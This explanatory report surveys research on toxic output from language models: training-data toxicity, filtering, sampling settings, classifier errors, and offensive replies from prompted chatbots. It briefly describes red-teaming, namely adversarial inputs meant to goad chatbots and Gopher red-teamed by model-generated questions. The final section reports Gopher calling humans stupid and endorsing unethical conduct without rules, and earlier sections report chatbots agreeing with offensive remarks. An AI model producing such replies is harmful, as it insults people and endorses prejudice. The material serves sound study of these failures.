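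The GLaM team links this pattern to models following the prompt too closely, for example by repeating its phrases. Gehman and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-2, but the effect was small. Prompts with more swear words tended to get continuations with more swear words (correlation 0.17). The corresponding correlations were 0.13 for words for minority groups and 0.08 for words for majority groups.

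Copying words is therefore probably only part of the explanation. A hostile first half also suggests that the text comes from a hostile document, such as an angry comment thread, so a base model continues in the same tone even when it uses different words. Such a continuation would correctly predict the text of many web pages, but it would be unwelcome as a reply from a product. The GLaM team notes that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem for an application.

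### Toxic text in the training data

A prompt can make an insult more probable, but the model learned to write insults from its training text, so Gehman and colleagues scored that text for toxicity. In GPT-2's training collection, 4.3% of documents were toxic, twice the share in OpenWebText, although OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. In a sample of the books used to train GPT-1, 9.1% of sentences were toxic. This is consistent with GPT-1 writing more toxic text than the other models when it had no prompt, although a share of sentences can't be compared directly with a share of documents.

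The team traced part of the toxic material to its source. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3%, came from links posted in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted, and these documents were more toxic than the rest. GPT-2's training text also included at least 63,000 documents linked from such communities. News sites rated poorly for factual reliability also had a larger share of toxic articles.

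For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large set of web pages. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored as toxic, partly because its makers had removed pages with words on a blocklist. Without a prompt, the model's toxicity probability was 0.16, equivalent to 0.7% per continuation. GPT-2's rate was 1.6%, a little more than twice as high, although its training text had seven times the share of toxic documents. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

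Further training gives better evidence because each run starts from the same model. Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText and another copy on a similar number of the most toxic. The least toxic documents had an average toxicity score of 0.02, and the most toxic had an average of 0.59.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
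|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 (1.6%) | 0.48 (2.6%) | 0.88 (8.1%) |
| After non-toxic text | 0.09 (0.4%) | 0.23 (1.0%) | 0.59 (3.5%) |
| After toxic text | 0.93 (10.1%) | 0.77 (5.7%) | 0.96 (12.1%) |

The training text changed the model's behaviour in both directions, most of all when there was no prompt. Ordinary GPT-2 was more likely to write something toxic after a non-toxic prompt than with no prompt, but the copy trained on toxic text was less likely to, because it wrote toxic text by default and an ordinary half-sentence was evidence that something milder should follow.

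Training on clean text did not erase what GPT-2 had learned earlier, since toxic prompts still produced a toxic continuation 59% of the time. Welbl and colleagues instead removed toxic documents before training. Their strictest filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, leaving 22% of the collection. The probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.44 to 0.17 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.41 on toxic ones. Filtering did not eliminate toxic output, presumably because some insults remain in documents with low overall scores. A model can also reuse what is in the prompt.

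With the strict filter, the model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its prediction error rose by only 7% on the least toxic documents but by 34% on the most toxic ones, as expected given that its training data contained very few of them.

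Both experiments are partly circular because the researchers used Perspective to choose the training text and to grade the output. If Perspective wrongly treats a harmless kind of writing as toxic, the filter removes it, the model writes less of it, and the score improves. Hartmann and colleagues criticize this practice across language model research. Human ratings are needed to tell whether the output became less offensive.

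### Errors in the toxicity scores

Three members of Gehman's team judged 100 continuations by GPT-2 and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. On 100 web documents written by people, agreement was 88%. Fragments written by a language model differ from the online comments that Perspective was trained on.

It is hard to correct for Perspective's errors using the 80% figure, partly because the paper does not state how the team picked the 100 continuations. In a random sample, only a few would have been toxic, and a program that called everything harmless would have agreed with the team more often than Perspective did. If the sample contained many high scores, 80% is a better result. Either way, the figure does not show whether false alarms or missed insults were more common.

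The 20-token limit causes some of the false alarms. Welbl and colleagues noticed that it can cut a harmless long word down to a rude short one. When they repeated the scoring with longer continuations that ended at a full sentence, the overall pattern was similar, and the scores tended to agree better with human ratings.

Those ratings came from a pool of 49 people, at least three of whom read each continuation with its prompt and judged whether it added to the prompt's toxicity. The team collected 300 continuations per model or method, oversampling those with high scores, and weighted the results to correct for this. On average, the methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered the human ratings, so cleaner training text did reduce toxicity as people judged it.

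The high scores became much less trustworthy, however. After the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The classifier had not changed, but there was much less toxic text for it to find. Suppose that a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| Texts that are really toxic | Correct flags per 1,000 texts | False flags per 1,000 texts | Flags that are correct |
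|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |

In this invented example, a method that removed nine tenths of the toxic output would reduce the number of flags only from 36 to 22. Any further reduction would have to come mostly from fewer flags on harmless text. Real interventions also change which harmless texts a model writes, so the number of false flags would not stay constant. But any attempt to measure very low rates with an imperfect classifier has the same problem.

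False alarms are more common on some subjects than others. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations by Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5. Words for minority groups occur unusually often in toxic comments, so a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat those words as signs of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw found this problem in its own early tests, where "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

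Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unfiltered model with tweets in African American English and tweets in a variety closer to that of white Americans. The toxicity probability, as scored by Perspective, was 0.72 for the first group and 0.59 for the second, but human raters gave the continuations nearly equal average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. With only 100 continuations per group, the human evaluation could have missed a moderate real difference, but its ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

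A filter built on these scores passes their bias on to the model. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made their model worse at predicting all kinds of text. The damage was greater for text about women than about men and for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and it was also greater for African American English. A lower toxicity rate can therefore mean both that a model writes fewer insults and that it has become worse at writing about some groups of people.

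Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective also systematically misses hate speech that readers recognize only from background knowledge. The measured rates in RealToxicityPrompts therefore include some harmless text about minorities and leave out some hostile text that avoids rude words. No study here measures how far these two kinds of error offset each other in the original continuations, so the true rates are not necessarily lower than the measured ones.

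It is now difficult to repeat the experiment as Gehman and colleagues ran it. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective or for larger quotas after February 2026, and the service closes at the end of 2026. Teams that still have access can run the prompts through newer models, but Perspective has been retrained and now gives this material lower toxicity scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts, only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, while far more changed from toxic to non-toxic.

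## How sampling settings change offensive output: GPT-2 and CTRL

Gehman and colleagues ran their models at a single setting, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so their rates do not show how much sampling affects toxicity. Xu and colleagues varied the sampling procedure while keeping the models and prompts fixed. More random sampling made the output more toxic for ordinary prompts but less toxic for offensive ones.

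### Story ideas and toxic half-sentences

The team tested GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and CTRL (1.6 billion). They used 5,000 story ideas from the WritingPrompts collection, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", to represent normal use, and the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts to represent an extreme case. The models generated up to 200 tokens per prompt, ten times Gehman and colleagues' limit, and Perspective scored only the continuation.

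The reported result is the average score over 5,000 continuations, not a failure rate. An average of 0.2 could mean that every story is slightly rude, or that a fifth are extremely toxic and the rest harmless. If the 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues describe was already in place, the scores also exclude roughly the second half of a 200-token story.

With story prompts, average toxicity rose with k in top-k sampling. In top-p sampling, toxicity did not rise until p reached about 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL. Lowering the temperature reduced toxicity. With toxic prompts, these trends reversed, and every sampling method produced more toxic text than with story prompts.

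Xu and colleagues show most of this as curves, but they also give exact averages for GPT-2 Large at three values of k:

| Prompts | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story ideas | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| Toxic half-sentences | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.470 |

The fall with toxic prompts is steady but small. Story prompts show no rise over this range, so the reported increase must come from larger values of k. The prompt matters far more here than k. Switching from story ideas to toxic half-sentences adds at least 0.26 to the average, while quadrupling k changes it by about 0.02 at most.

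### The tail and the head of the distribution

A top-p of 0.9 removes the least probable tokens at each step, which together hold up to about 10% of the probability. Raising p to 0.9 did not make GPT-2's stories more toxic, so Xu and colleagues conclude that offensive tokens mostly lie in the last 10% of GPT-2's distribution and the last 20% of CTRL's. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect because it makes these improbable tokens even less likely.

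After a hostile half-sentence, an insult may be the most probable next word. Cutting off the tail then removes harmless alternatives and shifts part of their probability to the insult. The table compares the earlier three-token example, in which the offensive token had probability 0.01, with an invented hostile prompt. After the hostile prompt, the three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and only the first is offensive.

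| Setting | Offensive token, ordinary prompt | Offensive token, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Unchanged (T = 1) | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.78 |
| Top-k of 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Greedy selection | 0 | 1 |

The same change of setting can therefore help with one prompt and do harm with another.

Perspective scored whole continuations, however, so the experiment does not directly show which tokens were offensive. An improbable word can be harmless in itself and still turn a story toward a fight or a crude joke, much as improbable words led GPT-3's news articles off their subject. The rise in toxicity above a p of 0.9 shows that sampling improbable words leads to more toxic stories, whether the words are offensive themselves or steer the story toward offensive content.

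A second experiment by the same team suggests that the most probable tokens affect toxicity in ordinary stories too. They trained a small GPT-2 on toxic text generated by GPT-2 Large, so that it favoured offensive words. At each step, they then took GPT-2 Large's ten most probable tokens and replaced their probabilities with new ones that favoured the tokens the toxic model rated as unlikely. Average toxicity fell from 0.216 to 0.140 with story prompts and from 0.492 to 0.261 with toxic prompts.

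Both conditions used a top-k of 10, which had already removed less likely tokens, so those tokens did not contribute to the reduction. About a third of the average score on story prompts thus depended on choices among the ten most likely tokens. The new probabilities did not reflect how well each of these tokens fitted the story, so some of the reduction may be due to stranger writing. The team collected no human ratings. Mentions of minority groups also fell by about half, a side effect similar to one Welbl and colleagues found when they filtered training text.

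### Why beam search did badly

Beam search looks for a continuation with high total probability. At each step, it extends a fixed number of partial texts, the beam size, by one token and keeps the most probable results. With toxic prompts, it raised toxicity markedly, especially with a larger beam. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the multi-step search, which favours probable tokens at each step and reinforces that preference over the whole text.

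An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the next word is either mild, with probability 0.6, or the start of a stock insult, with probability 0.4. Many words could follow the mild one, and the most likely has a probability of 0.3. The insult is a set phrase, so its second word has a probability of 0.9.

- Mild continuation: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- Insult: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Greedy selection picks the mild word because it compares only the probabilities of the first word. Ordinary sampling starts the insult 40% of the time. Beam search with a beam size of 2 keeps both openings, compares the total probability of each phrase, and always produces the insult. A larger beam can also keep an insult whose first word was quite unlikely, if the rest of the phrase is predictable enough to offset that low probability.

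Beam search also produced repetitive and relatively toxic stories, and the team advises against it for creative writing. They recommend a top-p of 0.8 or 0.9, or a top-k between 20 and 40, which keeps toxicity fairly low without making the writing repetitive. They report that no settings reduced toxicity to an acceptable level, so they developed the re-ranking method.

### From one token to a whole story

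Even a very small chance per token matters in a text of 200 tokens. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being offensive, independently of the others, the chance of at least one offensive token is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%

Halving the chance per token to 0.05% reduces this to 9.5%, slightly more than half. The benefit is smaller when the risk is high.

| Chance per token | At least one in 20 tokens | At least one in 200 tokens |
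|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Halving the risk that each token is offensive from 1% to 0.5% halves the average number of offensive words in a 200-token text, but reduces the number of texts containing any by only about a quarter.

Offensive words come in clusters in real text, because a character who swears once will probably swear again. Suppose an outburst starts at 0.02% of positions and contains five offensive words on average. Offensive words still make up 0.1% of the text, but only about 4% of 200-token stories contain any, compared with 18% if tokens were independent.

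Conservative sampling settings, such as a low temperature, probably make outbursts rarer but longer. Before the first insult, offensive words are in the low-probability tail of the model's distribution, and a low temperature suppresses them. Afterwards, the story so far resembles a toxic prompt, so a low temperature may make another insult more likely. Average scores cannot confirm this, because a few long outbursts and many short ones can produce the same average.

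### Whether GPT-2 amplified its training text

Xu and colleagues also scored 5,000 samples of WebText, GPT-2's training data, again with a limit of 200 tokens. The average score was 0.133. GPT-2's stories scored higher under all the common sampling methods, and the team suggests that the model may amplify the toxicity of its training text.

To look for a cause, they compared how often each token occurs in WebText with the average probability that GPT-2 gives it. The two were closely related (correlation 0.96), but GPT-2 gave somewhat too little probability to common tokens and too much to rare ones. If offensive words are rare, random sampling would produce them more often than people do.

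This mechanism is possible, but the comparison does not isolate it. WebText contains web pages of every kind, while the model was writing stories, which have villains, quarrels and dialogue. Human-written stories for the same prompts might also have scored well above 0.133. WritingPrompts includes such stories, and scoring them would have given a better baseline.

The results for top-k sampling also count against this explanation. With k at 10, the software discards all but the ten most likely tokens, so excess probability in the tail cannot make the output more toxic. If the model's flat tail were the main cause, its stories at this setting should have been no more toxic than WebText, and perhaps less, since human writers do use improbable words. Their average toxicity was higher than WebText's, at 0.216. Something else must account for most of that gap, and the difference between stories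 and web pages is the obvious candidate.

The evidence for the flatter distribution is also indirect. The published graph covers only the 200 most frequent tokens, which in English are mostly punctuation and words like "the", so it shows little about insults. The average probabilities also depend on which texts the team fed to the model. A model that predicted its training text perfectly would match the token frequencies when averaged over that text, but might not when averaged over stories.

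Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents were toxic, compared with about 1.6% of its unprompted continuations. These figures do not show whether GPT-2 amplifies the toxicity in its training data, because a whole document has far more room for an insult than a 20-token continuation. A proper test would compare passages of the same length and kind, and would sample from the model without changing its probabilities.

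### Negative text about groups of people

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, tested a wider range of settings on the small version of GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. The prompts were beginnings of sentences about people, such as "The man worked as", and each model wrote 100 continuations of every prompt at every setting. They measured negative sentiment and negative regard (whether a sentence portrays a group negatively) rather than toxicity.

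Both became more common as temperature, k or p increased. The increase was largest for groups that the model wrote about most favourably at low settings:

| Model and setting raised | Group | Negative regard, lowest | Negative regard, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature | Women | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-2, temperature | Men | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| GPT-Neo, top-p | Christians | 14.2% | 34.9% |
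| GPT-Neo, top-p | Atheists | 37.6% | 45.5% |

The tail explanation fits this pattern well. If negative words about atheists are already among the most likely continuations, sampling from more of the tail adds few new ones. For Christians, more of the negative words lie in the tail. As p went from 0.1 to 0.9, GPT-Neo's share of negative words rose from 0.34% to 1.67% in sentences about Christians, but only from 2.26% to 2.63% in sentences about atheists.

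The highest p in these tests was 0.9, so the whole increase happened over a range where Xu and colleagues saw no rise in toxicity for GPT-2. The results are compatible because the studies used different measures. A sentence about a man's arrest is negative without being rude, and a model can generate one without sampling especially improbable words.

However, low randomness can still produce offensive output with ordinary prompts. In one of Dhamala and colleagues' examples, a top-p of 0.2 produced a demeaning stereotype about a woman's work, while the matching sentence about a man described him as a mechanic. At 0.8, the output described the woman as a social worker. When the most likely continuation is a stereotype, excluding less likely tokens makes the model produce it more often.

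### Temperature in later models

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) varied GPT-4's temperature between 0 and 1. They found no clear correlation between temperature and toxicity, but noted that high randomness tends to make highly toxic replies more likely. The test used only ten ordinary prompts and the ten that had drawn the most toxic replies in a larger collection.

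The half of that test that used ordinary prompts had almost no chance of finding an effect. In the larger collection of 52,002 replies, the average score was 0.027 and only 13 replies scored above 0.5, about one in 4,000. Most of the prompts behind those 13 asked for abusive content or about offensive words. Even if a higher temperature made toxic replies ten times as common, a run of ten ordinary prompts would produce a toxic reply only about 2.5% of the time. Detecting a doubling would take tens of thousands of replies at each temperature.

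The low rate also suggests why temperature might matter less for an instruction-tuned model. If further training has made an insult extremely improbable, sampling at a temperature of 1 will still almost never select it. The effect of a temperature setting depends on how much probability remains on unlikely outputs. Tests between 0 and 1 cannot show this, because temperatures in that range never flatten the distribution.

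The sampling method also seems to matter little for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the prompts are toxic. *DecodingTrust* (2023) compared greedy selection with sampling from the full distribution on about 1,200 highly toxic prompts. With one wording of the instructions, the toxicity figures for GPT-3.5 were 0.15 with greedy selection and 0.12 with full sampling, and those for GPT-4 were 0.17 and 0.16. Greedy selection was slightly worse, as the GPT-2 results would predict, but changing the wording had a larger effect on GPT-4, raising its figures to 0.39 and 0.40.

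In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open instruction-tuned models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at a temperature of 2, well above the usual range. Between 0.72% and 1.40% of the new answers were judged harmful by at least two of three classifiers. Harm is a broader category than offence, and because the prompts came from safety benchmarks, ordinary requests would probably give lower figures.

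These percentages also overstate the effect of temperature. The team kept only prompts whose greedy answer the panel had judged harmless, so the starting rate was zero. Any later disagreement in the panel's judgements could only raise it.

The three-token example showed that a high temperature can stop top-p sampling from removing the tail, and the effect can be much larger with a real vocabulary. In one story written by Llama 3.1 8B, top-p sampling kept 4 candidate tokens at a temperature of 1 and 51,845 at a temperature of 2 (Roush, Nguyen and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026, *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*).

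Such a jump is possible because the tail contains so many tokens. Suppose ten sensible tokens each have a raw score of 15 and 50,000 others each have a score of 0. Together, the others hold about 0.15% of the probability at a temperature of 1, about 18% at 1.5, and 73% at 2. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) describes a similar effect in a toy model, where the share of nonsense tokens rises quickly above a certain temperature. Most of the tail is nonsense rather than abuse, so text sampled this way would become unreadable before it became especially offensive.

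Min-p sampling, a newer rule, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction m of the likeliest token's. It adapts to each step, but it also loosens if the software applies temperature first. In terms of the original probabilities, a token then survives if

P(t) / P(likeliest) ≥ m^T

With m at 0.1, min-p removes tokens that have less than 10% of the most likely token's probability at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that cutoff to 1%, measured in the probabilities at a temperature of 1. The offensive token in the ordinary example above has 1.1% of the most likely token's probability, so it would be removed at a temperature of 1 and kept at 2. Roush and colleagues found that min-p stopped collapsing at high temperatures when they chose the permitted tokens at a temperature of 1 and then applied the higher temperature. At the default temperature of 1, most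 of the rules they compared performed about equally well.

Their tests measured output quality, so the benefit for offensive text is an inference from how the rules work. The human ratings re-examined in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) also didn't measure offensiveness. They covered quality and diversity, and in almost all settings they showed no clear difference between min-p and either top-p or plain sampling.

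## Offensive replies from prompted chatbots: GPT-J, GPT-3 and Gopher

A base model acts as a chatbot when its prompt looks like the transcript of a conversation, because the natural continuation is the next speaker's reply. In 2021 and 2022, three teams tested chatbots made this way and found that 6% to 23% of GPT-J's replies were offensive, compared with 19% of GPT-3's and 3.7% of Gopher's. Each team took one reply per input, but the rates are a poor guide to which model was the safest because the teams used very different inputs.

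### Few-Shot Bot

Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Bot*, built a chatbot from GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, without any further training. The bot has one example dialogue for each of its "skills", such as getting to know someone or responding to their feelings. For each new message, the model calculates how probable the conversation so far would be after each example, and the software picks the best match:

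chosen skill = the skill s with the highest P(conversation | example dialogue for s)

The chosen example goes at the top of the prompt, the conversation follows, and the model writes the next reply. Madotto and colleagues used greedy selection, ended each reply at a line break, and added no safety filter.

For the offensiveness test, the bot had four skills, all based on collections of ordinary friendly chat. An abusive message is improbable after the examples for any of these skills, but the software still has to pick a skill. So when the bot replies to abuse, its prompt contains an example of pleasant small talk and probably no example of how to respond to an insult.

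The test comes from *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021). It has four sets of 180 inputs each. The safe inputs come from chats between crowd workers who were told to be pleasant, and the noisy real-world inputs come from Twitter. The unsafe inputs are messages that people had labelled unsafe. The adversarial inputs are conversations in which people tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive.

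A reply counts as offensive if at least one automatic detector flags it. The published percentages for Few-Shot Bot correspond to these counts:

| Inputs | Flagged replies | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11 of 180 | 6.1% | 3.4% to 10.6% |
| Noisy real-world | 16 of 180 | 8.9% | 5.5% to 14.0% |
| Unsafe | 33 of 180 | 18.3% | 13.4% to 24.6% |
| Adversarial | 42 of 180 | 23.3% | 17.8% to 30.0% |

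The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small counts. With p for the measured share, n for the number of replies and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The differences between the safe and Twitter inputs, and between the unsafe and adversarial inputs, could easily be due to chance. The rise from the first pair to the second is too large to attribute to chance.

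### Comparison with GPT-2 and BlenderBot

Madotto and colleagues compare their results with those Dinan and colleagues published for other chatbots, including GPT-2 and BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot trained on conversations. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other chatbots. Dinan and colleagues used three detectors: a list of offensive words, a safety classifier and Perspective. The results for Few-Shot Bot include only the first two, so its replies had one fewer chance of being flagged. The figures in brackets are for the safety classifier alone, which was used on all three chatbots.

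| Inputs | Few-Shot Bot | GPT-2 | BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6.1% (5.6%) | 12.8% (12.8%) | 2.8% (2.2%) |
| Noisy real-world | 8.9% (8.3%) | 11.1% (8.9%) | 15.0% (13.3%) |
| Unsafe | 18.3% (18.3%) | 40.6% (37.8%) | 28.3% (26.7%) |
| Adversarial | 23.3% (23.3%) | 36.1% (35.6%) | 23.3% (22.2%) |

Few-Shot Bot did much better than GPT-2 on the unsafe and adversarial inputs. The example dialogues, which GPT-2 did not have, may not fully explain the difference, because GPT-2 is also an older and smaller model and generated its replies differently. It used beam search with a beam size of 10 and a minimum length of 20 tokens. Xu and colleagues found that beam search makes replies to toxic prompts markedly more toxic, and the minimum length left more room for offensive content.

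BlenderBot had the lowest rate of offensive replies on safe inputs, but those inputs came from a collection of polite chats that its developers had used to train it. Its rate was five times as high on Twitter messages, while Few-Shot Bot's rate changed much less. The two chatbots had about the same rate on adversarial inputs.

### How much the detectors got wrong

Dinan and colleagues checked the detectors on 500 chat messages that people had labelled. The published percentages imply that 217 of them were unsafe. The word list caught only 15 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged one safe message. The safety classifier caught 107 (49%) and wrongly flagged 45 of the 283 safe messages (16%).

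If the classifier made mistakes at the same rates on Few-Shot Bot's replies, the true share of unsafe replies, r, would satisfy

flagged share = 0.49 r + 0.16 (1 − r)

For the adversarial inputs, the classifier flagged 23.3% of replies, which gives an r of about 22% because the missed replies and false alarms nearly cancel. The correction widens the confidence interval from 17.8% to 30.0% to about 6% to 42%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the classifier's own error rates.

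The same correction gives an impossible negative rate for the safe inputs, where the classifier flagged 5.6% of the replies. Its false-alarm rate must therefore be lower in ordinary chat than in the 500 messages, which came from conversations designed to provoke. Most of the ten replies it flagged could still be false alarms. It was trained to recognize messages that are not OK to send to someone you have just met online, which is a broader category than insults. On the safe inputs, it flagged a BlenderBot reply expressing a preference for whiskey over wine.

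### GPT-3 in Reddit threads

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, had GPT-3 add a comment to each of 2,000 Reddit threads. The prompt began "The following is a conversation thread between multiple people on Reddit", followed by the existing comments, each labeled by writer (U1, U2 and so on). It included no worked examples, but the earlier comments had a similar effect because they gave the model several samples of how people in that thread wrote. The team used the base version, davinci, with a top-p of 0.9.

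Crowd workers judged 389 of the 2,000 replies offensive, or 19%. The range from sampling error alone is about 18% to 21%.

The team, like Gehman and colleagues, deliberately included many offensive threads, so this rate does not apply to ordinary Reddit threads. Half of the threads came from communities known for offensive content, and half from Reddit as a whole. In half of the threads from each source, a classifier had rated the last comment at least 70% likely to be offensive. Only a quarter of the threads were a random sample from Reddit as a whole.

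The labelling rule also raised the rate. Five workers read each thread, and two votes were enough to label a reply as offensive. "Maybe" counted as a vote. Suppose that 30% of all possible readers would find a certain reply offensive. The chance that at least two of five readers do is

1 − 0.7^5 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7^4 ≈ 47%

If the team had required three votes, the chance would have been 16%. A low threshold makes sense for a safety test, where missing an offensive reply is worse than flagging a borderline one. The resulting labels also agreed well with an in-house annotator's careful labels on 40 threads. But the workers often disagreed about the chatbots' replies, so a stricter rule would probably have given a noticeably lower rate.

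GPT-3 was still less offensive than the Reddit users whose conversations it joined. It was more offensive than DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit threads, which gave 179 offensive replies. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training text. This removed most of the swearing from its replies, but not insults in clean language. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a word or phrase from a list of profanities, compared with 40% for GPT-3 and 66% for Reddit users. Length may explain some of the difference between GPT-3 and DialoGPT, because GPT-3's replies were more than twice as long in a later test by the same team.

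### Replies that agree with an offensive remark

A reply can be directly offensive, meaning that it insults a person or group itself, or contextually offensive, meaning that it agrees with someone else's offensive remark. For example, "I agree with you!" is harmless after a comment about the weather, but not after a claim that some group of people is stupid. A detector that scores only the reply, as Perspective does, cannot distinguish these cases.

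Most of GPT-3's offensive replies were offensive in themselves, but Baheti and colleagues also found a considerable number that were offensive only in context. GPT-3 and DialoGPT were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

People did this even more. In the same threads, 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply, so the replies come mainly from users who share its view. A base model trained on such threads learns that offensive comments often get support, and the disapproval of users who don't reply is missing from its training data.

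Agreeing with an offensive comment does not always make a reply offensive, however. Workers labelled 91% of the human comments that agreed with an earlier offensive remark as offensive. But when BlenderBot replied to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, annotators found that 26.0% of its replies agreed with the comment and only 13.6% were offensive. So at least 12.4% of its replies agreed without being judged offensive, which is nearly half of those that agreed. Many began with a bland phrase such as "I know, right?". DialoGPT agreed less often (21.2%) but was offensive more often (26.0%).

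Few-Shot Bot also uses Dinan and colleagues' test of whether a chatbot agrees with 510 short statements, each of which attributes a bad quality to a group of people. The software cannot measure agreement directly, so it uses three rough signs: a positive tone, the absence of words like "not", and a flag from a classifier that reads the statement and the reply together.

| Chatbot | Positive tone | No negation | Flagged by the classifier |
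|---|---|---|---|
| Few-Shot Bot | 81% | 70% | 47% |
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) | 63% | 6% | 25% |
| DialoGPT | 76% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 15% | 89% |

Madotto and colleagues call the first two figures for their bot alarmingly high and recommend adding a safety layer before any use. The signs are unreliable, though. More than half of DialoGPT's replies begin with puzzlement about why the user is being downvoted and then agree with the statement, so they support it despite containing a negation. The classifier is probably the best of the three signs because it takes the statement into account. By the classifier's measure, Few-Shot Bot was about twice as likely as BlenderBot to give an unacceptable reply, although the two had similar rates on the adversarial inputs.

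The same test gives a striking example of how much the wording of a prompt matters. Each statement comes in three versions, with the plain claim, the claim with "usually" added, and the claim with "I think" in front. BlenderBot's three replies got the same verdict from the classifier in only 57% of cases. If the verdicts on the three replies were unrelated, each with a 24.7% chance of a flag, all three would match in

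0.247^3 + 0.753^3 ≈ 44%

of cases. Trivial changes in wording thus had almost as much effect on the verdict as drawing three replies at random from the whole test. BlenderBot used beam search, which always gives the same reply to the same input, so chance in sampling cannot explain the changes.

### Gopher's polite prompt

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and is the largest of the three base models. A fixed, hand-written prompt turned it into a chatbot called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. The prompt introduces an AI assistant that is "respectful, polite and inclusive", then gives a sample conversation of 13 exchanges. In the sample, Gopher names the US president but declines to compare him with his predecessor, asks the user to rephrase a string of random letters, avoids a sexist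 answer to a word puzzle, and refers a user with a tingling leg to a doctor. The real conversation follows, and the software samples Gopher's reply with a top-p of 0.8.

The Gopher base model generated 500,000 different test questions by continuing a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Most were ordinary conversation starters about work, family, romance or hobbies. A classifier flagged 18,444 of Gopher's replies (3.7%) as offensive. With half a million replies, the sampling error is only about ±0.05 percentage points.

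Classifier error matters much more. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher that the team had trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. It uses both the conversation and the reply, and flags the reply if it assigns at least a 50% probability that the reply is offensive. It was right 84.5% of the time on conversations of the kind it was trained on. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless replies to the 500,000 questions, nearly 10,000 flags would be false alarms, more than half of the total. It would also miss some offensive replies, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 3.7%.

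With questions meant to provoke it, Gopher's rate of offensive replies ranged from about 8% to 42%.

### Offensive replies to innocent questions

Only 2.3% of the 500,000 questions were themselves offensive, according to the classifier. Inoffensive questions led to most of the offensive replies, accounting for 3.1 of the 3.7 percentage points. The failure rate for each kind of question follows from these figures:

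- Inoffensive questions: 3.1 / 97.7 ≈ 3.2%
- Offensive questions: 0.6 / 2.3 ≈ 26%

Offensive questions were about eight times as likely as other questions to get an offensive reply, but they were too rare to add much to the total.

Some of the failures were unprovoked insults. When asked how it had felt when it first heard about a project, Gopher generated a reply that called humans stupid, and when asked about its pet peeve, it generated a complaint about stupid questions. Questions about embarrassing moments often got vulgar or sexual replies. Questions about what Gopher would do without rules or consequences often got replies that accepted the premise and described something unethical.

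Hostility towards humans was a recurring theme, which the prompt may have inadvertently encouraged. It presents the speaker as a very clever AI that is different from its human user. Text about such machines includes plenty of fiction in which they despise people or take over the world. Perez and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the Bayesian account of prompts.

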